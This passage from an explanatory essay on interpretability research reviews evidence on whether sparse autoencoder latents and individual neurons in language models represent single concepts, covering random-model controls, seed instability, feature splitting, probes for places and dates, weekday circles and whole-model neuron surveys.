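$$W\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The result is still a sum of a few directions in the same amounts, but the directions have changed. An SAE can learn the new ones about as easily as the old. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with an activation function also preserve this kind of structure and may add to it. They don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

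The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues looked at what the latents represented, while the fuzzing score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent activates. A latent that responds only to "span" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also found that random models scored relatively low when they were small, which agrees with the one-layer result, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

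Trained and random models still differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A wide spread isn't enough on its own, because latents in the noise control had one too. The more convincing latents respond to many different tokens and have a description that predicts when they activate. A latent that responds to "Danube", "Thames" and "Volga" is therefore better evidence that the model has learned something than one that responds only to "Danube", even if both have perfect descriptions.

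### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the latents' directions at their random starting values. In another, they did the same to the encoder weights, which determine what activates each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

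The table gives two of their measures for Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The editing score is higher when a change alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, but leaves others intact, such as what language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU design) | Editing score (BatchTopK design) |
|---|---|---|
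| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Average description scores were also close, at 0.88 for soft-frozen directions and 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

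But the soft-frozen SAE, which comes closest to full training, is much less random than it sounds. Each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is the angle for a cosine of 0.8. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of almost any direction learned in training, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept, nearly thirty times the typical chance value. The encoder is also free to learn.

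The properly frozen versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had a description score above 0.7, which is poor for an SAE but surprisingly good for latents with random encoder weights. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by luck, so one attractive latent found by searching is weak evidence.

The same study also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The test is hard because, with about 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions, the typical false signal is about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, but it was not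 impossible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations quite well without finding the features that produced them.

### Training the SAE again

If latents belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the latents' encoder weights and once with their directions, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

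By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when the team compared nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, and the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Anyone listing a model's place-name latents from a single SAE could find or miss this one depending on the seed.

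Agreement between SAEs depends a good deal on their design. ReLU SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Agreement fell as SAEs got larger. This fits poorly with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would return the model's true features, which would lead us to expect larger SAEs to agree more.

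In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they looked for a similar direction in every other run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity.

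The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Two different sets of directions can both describe the same space correctly, even if a direction in one set has no counterpart in the other. In an artificial example with 100 known features, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of them in a single plane. Those 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, while the other 80 came back almost every time.

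When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that stayed stable when the SAE was retrained fell sharply, although descriptions could still score well. Retraining thus revealed a problem that was not visible in the description scores.

Insufficient training explains some of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one designed for 500 million tokens. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good at 5 million. But more data doesn't seem to remove the disagreement entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

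### Training the model again

Changing the SAE's seed tests whether the method gives consistent results for one model, but not whether a second model trained the same way would learn the same units. For neurons, researchers can answer that second question without an SAE.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the average they got with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, but admitted that no threshold is principled.

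Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality, compared with about 4% in a smaller model. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. For example, 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up, found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the model's loss.

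These results suggest that a neuron found in several models is a good candidate for having one meaning. They are much weaker evidence about the other neurons, since one model might represent Canada with a single neuron and another with three. A neuron is a real part of its own model even if no other model has a copy, whereas a latent that disappears when the SAE's seed changes might never have been a unit of the model.

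Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models, each with its own SAE. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, and the Arabic-script latent's match was closer than most. The median neuron's correlation was 0.46, which suggests that directions are more consistent across models than individual neurons are. The comparison probably favours latents somewhat, however, because each latent had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512. When a latent has no good match, the cause could also be a difference between the models or only between the SAEs, since both changed.

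### How "location" splits into countries and cities

Researchers also choose how many latents an SAE has. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number, they found several narrower latents in place of broad ones, a change they call feature splitting. Their smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing that promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one had separate latents for machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and for abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". The many latents for "the" discussed earlier fit this pattern, and a still larger SAE had more than a hundred of them.

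To see why this happens, suppose a model represents each city as 3 units of a "place" direction, 2 units of a direction for its country and 1 unit of a direction for the city itself, with all the directions at right angles to each other. There are ten countries with ten cities each. The penalty is the total latent activation, as before.

| Latents available | Active on "Paris" | Squared error | Penalty |
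|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for location | Location | 5 | 3.0 |
| 10, one for each country | France | 1 | 3.6 |
| 100, one for each city | Paris | 0 | 3.7 |
| 111, for place, countries and cities separately | Place, France and Paris | 0 | 6.0 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with room for only one latent about places does best by learning something like "location". With room for ten, it can reduce the error by learning countries, and with room for a hundred, it can learn cities. A set of latents that separates the directions the model actually uses would rebuild the activations equally well, but training favours the hundred city latents because they incur a smaller penalty. The "location" latent then disappears, even though the model's representation of places hasn't changed.

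Real SAEs contain latents at several of these levels. One of the larger SAEs trained by Bricken and colleagues had separate latents for Australia, Canada and Africa, and each promoted the names of places in its region where a place name would be grammatical.

### The dispute over canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size of SAE gives a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided further).

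Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In the place-name example, adding a "Paris" latent to an SAE that already has "location" makes the reconstruction worse, because it then includes the "place" part twice and the error on "Paris" rises from 5 to 9. A latent for something the smaller SAE missed should reduce the error instead. They found both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For instance, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in an SAE with 768 latents resembled it.

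To test whether latents were atomic, a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", was trained on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on a model's activations. It described each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

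This is good evidence that large SAEs combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart, as the city latents do in the table. It is weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is nothing more than its parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Anything unique to Einstein would appear in very few directions, so a small meta-SAE would probably leave it out. The parts may not be atomic either, since "scientists" could presumably be divided into physicists and chemists. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

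One reply is that features form a hierarchy with no privileged level. "Location", "France" and "Paris" could all be real features, just as a continent, a country and a city are all real places. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view and suggest treating feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can then be divided again.

This seems a reasonable answer to the objection that latents are not atomic. A latent for France can be monosemantic even if a larger SAE would divide it into cities. But anyone who accepts this answer has to give up on counting a model's features, because the total depends on the grain. A simple tree also doesn't fit the evidence very well. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split when they enlarged their SAEs, and Einstein belongs under both "scientists" and "German".

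Some researchers have built the levels into the SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, a small group of latents has to rebuild the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages training to keep "location" even when there is room for every city. The researcher still chooses the number of levels. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that using three groups instead of the usual five improved reconstruction but made absorption worse, while using ten slightly reduced absorption but lowered the description scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next.

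A hierarchy can explain why SAEs of different sizes disagree, but not why SAEs of the same size do. Concepts that need several dimensions could explain both. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that if a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once, an SAE can reconstruct it accurately only by splitting it among many latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that such a concept can have several equally valid sets of latents, so SAEs trained with different seeds should be expected to learn different sets. Location may be such a concept, since specifying a position on a map takes at least two numbers.

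## Places and dates as maps rather than detectors

A model could represent location with a detector for each country or region, active only for places inside it. Or it could use a few continuous coordinates, such as a direction along which activations increase steadily from south to north. Every place on Earth has some value along such a direction. Someone who looked only at the examples with the highest values would see places in the far north and probably call the direction an Arctic detector.

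### Reading coordinates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for coordinates with linear probes. They ran the name of a place through a language model and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. If $\mathbf{a}$ is that activation vector, the probe's prediction of the latitude is

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$$

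Ridge regression chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, on large weights. Another set of weights predicts the longitude.

The main dataset had 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. Other datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, and dates such as the years in which historical figures died. The table gives the probes' R² on names they were not trained on. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

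| Dataset | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures' years of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The result has also held up in newer models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recovered latitude and longitude from all 17 models it tested, with an R² between about 0.43 and 0.68.

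However, the researcher chooses the coordinates. In *There is a Globe in Your LLM*, jacob_drori trained probes to predict a landmark's position on a three-dimensional globe instead of a flat map. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses latitude and longitude.

### Could the map be a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a more serious objection, which is that the model might have only an on/off detector for each country. A probe could multiply each detector's output by the latitude of its country and add up the results. This would give every French city a latitude of about 47 degrees and every Kenyan city a latitude of about 0, which is a fairly good map of the world. But the map would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

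To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the coordinates of that country's places. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for real coordinates, because the model might also have detectors for regions that cross borders.

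Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the map can be explained by knowing which country each place is in. One comparison used GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Another used only a perfect list of each place's country, and predicted that each place was at its country's average position.

| Source of the prediction | R² for latitude | Correlation with latitude within countries |
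|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Perfect list of countries | 0.96 | 0 |

The list of countries scores higher than Llama-2, although it doesn't distinguish Marseille from Lille. A high R² on a world map is therefore poor evidence for anything finer than country detectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors tested did worse than guessing the continent's average position.

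But the same study contains some of the better evidence for finer coordinates. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could linearly predict. This eliminated almost all of the accuracy on the world map, but a probe trained on what remained could still order places within countries, which country detectors alone couldn't do. The correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

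Barenholtz mainly argues that much of this information is already available from word associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a possible explanation of where such a map comes from. How often the names of two places occur together depends mostly on the distance between them, and in word-embedding models this is enough to produce a curved, map-like sheet. Even if a model learned its map from word associations, it could still use it.

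### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons tracked coordinates or dates quite well on their own, somewhat like CLIP's region neurons. In the smallest Llama-2 model, holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book in prompts ending "was written in 19".

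Their evidence for "space neurons" is harder to interpret. When they set one such neuron to zero, the ten predictions that worsened most were all in passages about climate, often where the next token was a code for a tropical climate. When they did the same to another, many of the worst-affected predictions were of the word "Europe". The neurons clearly affect the model's predictions, but these examples would fit a climate detector and a Europe detector just as well as neurons that encode a coordinate.

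Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the spatial representations of two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that if the text mentioned Tokyo, the team moved the activation towards or away from the one the probe associated with Tokyo's actual coordinates. Moving it away made the models worse at naming the country a city is in. That is evidence that the models use the direction, but country detectors could produce the same result. A swap, like the one that replaced Texas with California, would be a better test. If moving Tokyo to the coordinates of Lyon made the model answer "France", and moving it a little further east made it answer "Switzerland", country detectors would be a less natural explanation.

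In the most careful recent test, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2's activations on their names. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth for the first person changed to match.

An ordinary regression probe, with no penalty on large weights, fitted the birth years best, but swapping values along its direction had essentially no effect on the predicted decade. A ridge probe, which does penalize large weights, fitted less well, but swaps along its direction roughly halved the squared error between the model's answer and the second person's decade.

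The reason is visible in the formula for a probe's weight. If we describe activations using uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the birth year}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction really carries the birth year, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Another carries nothing, but has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance and a variance of only 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the useless direction dominates. If $\lambda/n$ is 1, the weights become 0.25 and 0.0001.

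Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes, which partly protects against this problem. However, they chose $\lambda$ for accurate predictions, whereas Emneby and colleagues chose it for its effect on the model's answers. Even the best direction only partly controlled the answers, and nobody has shown that the same method works for latitude and longitude.

### Weekdays in a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. They suggest latitude and longitude as a pair that might split into two independent features. The two aren't quite independent, though, since most places at India's longitude are north of the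 equator and most at Brazil's are south of it.

Days of the week are a clearer case. If Monday is day 0, a model could put day $k$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

so that the seven days lie in order around a circle. Neither coordinate is enough by itself, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. Nor are the coordinates independent, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0.

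Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. The plots showed days, months and years of the twentieth century in circular order in GPT-2, and days and months in the larger Mistral 7B. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

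So the circle represents the starting day in a form that the model uses, but this doesn't show that the model adds two days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but solved only eight of the 49 weekday problems. The team also said they had found few other interpretable features of this kind and didn't know why.

There is some evidence that the circle of weekdays is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. *Manifold Steering*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a matching circular structure in Llama's activations and output behaviour, which also suggests that the circle is a path a model can move along.

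Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the space between the days is mostly empty. When they moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, the model's output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly only when they intervened near the end of the model. They also reproduced the shifts for early and late times, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

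The most direct test used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the circle.

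These results make the weekdays look more like seven detectors whose directions happen to form a circle. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the results may not apply to places, whose locations vary continuously.

### Counting characters along a curve

The best evidence for a continuous variable comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

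The team's average activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. Such a curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning that one number gives the position along it, as distance does on a winding road. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would usually suggest that the model stores it along a single direction.

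The curve has practical advantages. If 150 counts lay along a straight ray, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need an enormous vector. A model can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that, just before the line is full, it lines up with a similar curve for the line width.

The team found the curve using ten latents from a relative of the SAE, each active over a limited range of character counts. One responded at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them. Together the ten latents closely approximated all 150 average positions.

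Replacing the position on the curve with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of whether to break the line. Removing the six dimensions greatly harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar latents in open models and noted that automatic descriptions often miss their role in counting.

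### Three regional latents, one position

Latents for places could work the same way. For example, five cities might lie along a straight, 1,000-kilometre railway, with three latents that respond most strongly at 0, 500 and 1,000 km. Each latent's activation would fall steadily to zero over 500 km.

| City | Position (km) | "Western" latent | "Central" latent | "Eastern" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
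| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 700 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the three latents' activations by 0, 500 and 1,000 and adding the results gives every city's exact position. For D, this is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700. A linear probe would therefore get an R² of 1, although anyone who looked at the top examples would report three regional detectors. No single latent is a coordinate, since the central latent's activation of 0.4 for B could equally belong to a city at 800 km.

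True on/off detectors would respond identically to A and B, because both are in the west. Activation strengths distinguish the two, so tests that record only whether a latent is active would miss the difference. For the same reason, the ordering of places within countries is more informative than the accuracy of the whole world map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models locate places in much this way, using a mesh of reference points at several scales and representing each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

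The boundaries of such latents may depend partly on the SAE. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the same artificial circle into 4, 8 and 24 arcs, although the circle has no natural dividing points. For the character count, however, Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. They suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor, which longitude, for example, doesn't have.

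Whether the central latent is monosemantic depends on how we describe its concept. If the concept is "between 250 and 750 km" and cities are spread evenly, only half of the cities that activate the latent fit the description, though every city with an activation above 0.5 does. If the concept is "near the 500 km mark", the weak activations are correct too, because they correspond to cities further from that mark. Under the second description, the latent is monosemantic over its whole range, but it still isn't the unit that represents location. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reaches a similar conclusion about SAEs trained on real models, where only the whole group of latents captures the shape of the concept.

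The difference matters when someone switches off the central latent. If it is a detector for the central region, the model should stop treating D as central. If later layers add up the three latents as above, D moves from 700 km to 400 km, which is still in the central region.

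## What share of a model's units carries one concept: surveys of whole models

Researchers chose most of the units described so far because they looked interesting, either for a clear meaning or for a puzzling mixture of meanings. A model could contain thousands of detectors as clear as the best of these and still consist mostly of neurons that nobody can interpret. To learn what a typical neuron is like, researchers have to test every neuron or a random sample.

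### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata quotes two estimates that differ by a factor of about fifty. One is from the OpenAI project he started, published in 2023, and the other is from his recent work on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model.

| | OpenAI project (2023) | Preliminary audits (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Method | GPT-4 describes each neuron from excerpts, then predicts its activations | AI agents form hypotheses about each neuron and test them |
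| Result | About 1.7% interpretable, by the team's most generous measure | Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The 2023 figure counts the neurons that the tools could explain, so the other 98% may include neurons with a single obscure meaning as well as polysemantic ones. The blinded rating of neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where the median score was 0, has the same limitation.

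Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. He treats the 90% figure as rough and says he kept it in the essay because early readers felt lost without a number. When he examined some small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, the figure was closer to 97%. But the 97% is the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures, an easier standard than having one main job. We get about the same figure by adding the neuron poles with two related jobs to those with one.

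The audits are more convincing if the descriptions also predict which new texts will activate a neuron. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes a test of this on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used the existing descriptions to write texts that should activate each neuron and texts with similar meanings that should not. For the descriptions that the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. If both kinds of text were equally common, predictions based on the descriptions would be right a little over 82% of the time.

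That is a fairly demanding test, because near misses are much harder to tell apart than random text. But it can't reveal a second meaning, because the agents based every text on the description. A neuron that responds to both rivers and chess moves would pass easily if its description mentioned only rivers.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

As DeepTech深科技 points out, the two estimates are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Running the new agents on GPT-2 and the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B could separate the causes. If the agents could explain most of GPT-2's neurons, the improvement would come mainly from the tools.

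Without that experiment, we have only hints. Cammarata thinks newer architectures produce more readable neurons, as in his retrained InceptionV1. Size alone probably isn't the explanation, since scores in the 2023 project fell as the models got larger. Tools probably matter a good deal, because GPT-4 was given only a neuron's excerpts and activations in 2023, whereas the agents can also inspect its connections, run experiments and look for counterexamples. Some of the improvement came well before the 2026 audits. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons had an average simulation score of 0.61 in 2024, compared with 0.147 for one GPT-2 layer in 2023. But Choi and colleagues also used a different model, separated positive from negative activations, and kept the best of 25 descriptions.

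The result can depend on the measure, even for the same neurons. In 2023, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's most generous measure gave 1.7%, roughly five times as much.

Counting poles instead of neurons raises the figure too. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even these neurons may have two meanings, like the one in Llama that responds to the Pacific Northwest at one pole and to phrases such as "east coast" at the other. The share of neurons that are monosemantic could therefore be well below 90%. The difference may be smaller, because some neurons, including the "John" neuron, have substantial activations of only one sign.

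The range of activations that a survey examines matters even more. Suppose a neuron for the Titanic is strongly active on 100 of a million tokens. A survey of all tokens above the neuron's 97th percentile will include 30,000 tokens, and those 100 will make up 0.3% of them. A survey of tokens above half of the neuron's maximum might include only the 100. The same neuron could therefore look polysemantic in the first survey and monosemantic in the second. Cammarata prefers to trust the range that each neuron has learned, and is somewhat against imposing a standard cut-off on every neuron. That is reasonable for understanding a particular neuron, but it makes percentages from different surveys harder to compare.

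How broadly a concept is defined adds further uncertainty. The hypothetical foreign-language neuron from earlier had a specificity of 40% for Russian and 96% for non-English text. If many neurons are like that, the choice of whether to group languages could change the overall share by several percentage points. Cammarata also says that the share depends on how deep in the network the neurons are.

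Definitions probably still don't explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues tested some of the best descriptions from 2023 and found that only about half of the inputs that activated the neurons matched the descriptions. The new descriptions seem to do better on randomly chosen neurons, though the two tests differ. Researchers can therefore probably describe far more neurons now than in 2023, but the 90% figure is much less certain.

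### Tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

A month after the essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion study that describes its methods in more detail. They tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts. A small network called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the neurons in the others are inactive for that token. The model also has a shared expert that is always active.

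The team first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change the shared expert. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2 beforehand, it rose by 0.058, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

They also found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is a better reason to focus on strong activations than their being easier to interpret. But it doesn't show that strong activations have a single meaning, since a neuron could be strongly active on only a few tokens and still respond to both citations and Korean.

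To study meaning, Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron by its computational role. They worked out what a neuron was doing on particular texts and grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron that helps predict place names in one group of texts and weather terms in another would have two modes, even if the texts shared a lot of vocabulary.

Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. Weighting modes by their effect shows what a neuron mainly does, but it is a more lenient test than asking whether the neuron has only one meaning. The Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode could count as having mostly one mode, even though a monitor that used it to detect Colorado would sometimes respond to tornadoes.

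A lenient clustering method could find one main mode in almost anything, so the study includes random directions as a baseline. A random direction mixes many neurons with arbitrary weights, so if neurons are natural units, it should combine roles that are separate in individual neurons. The best evidence that neurons are natural units is therefore how much better they do than random directions. Earlier tests of this kind gave conflicting results. Random directions did as well as single coordinates in BERT but far worse than single units in a scene-recognition network.

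### How well the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron they evaluated. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this task fairly easy, as in the earlier example where "places" did as well as "rivers". A 5% error rate also matters more when a neuron is rarely active, as it did for the human raters looking for lizards. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong about 5% of both the active and the inactive ones, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks would activate the neuron.

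In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. The simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulation would undo about 0.006.

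OpenAI's team wanted to use a similar measure in 2023 but found that it needed too much computation. Unlike a correlation, such a measure has the advantage of weighting mistakes by how much they affect the model. A description can score well while missing many weak activations, but not if it predicts only activations that don't affect the model. The disadvantage is that a rare second meaning would hardly lower the score.

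The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to. Like the strongest examples, though, it is weak evidence of a single meaning by itself, because a neuron with two meanings can reach a record activation through just one of them.

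Tigges and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay. They argue that the activations that matter to the model have a few functions, which a short description can cover. They still judge some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic, and their finding about modes applies to "the majority", so it doesn't confirm the 90% figure for the other model.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

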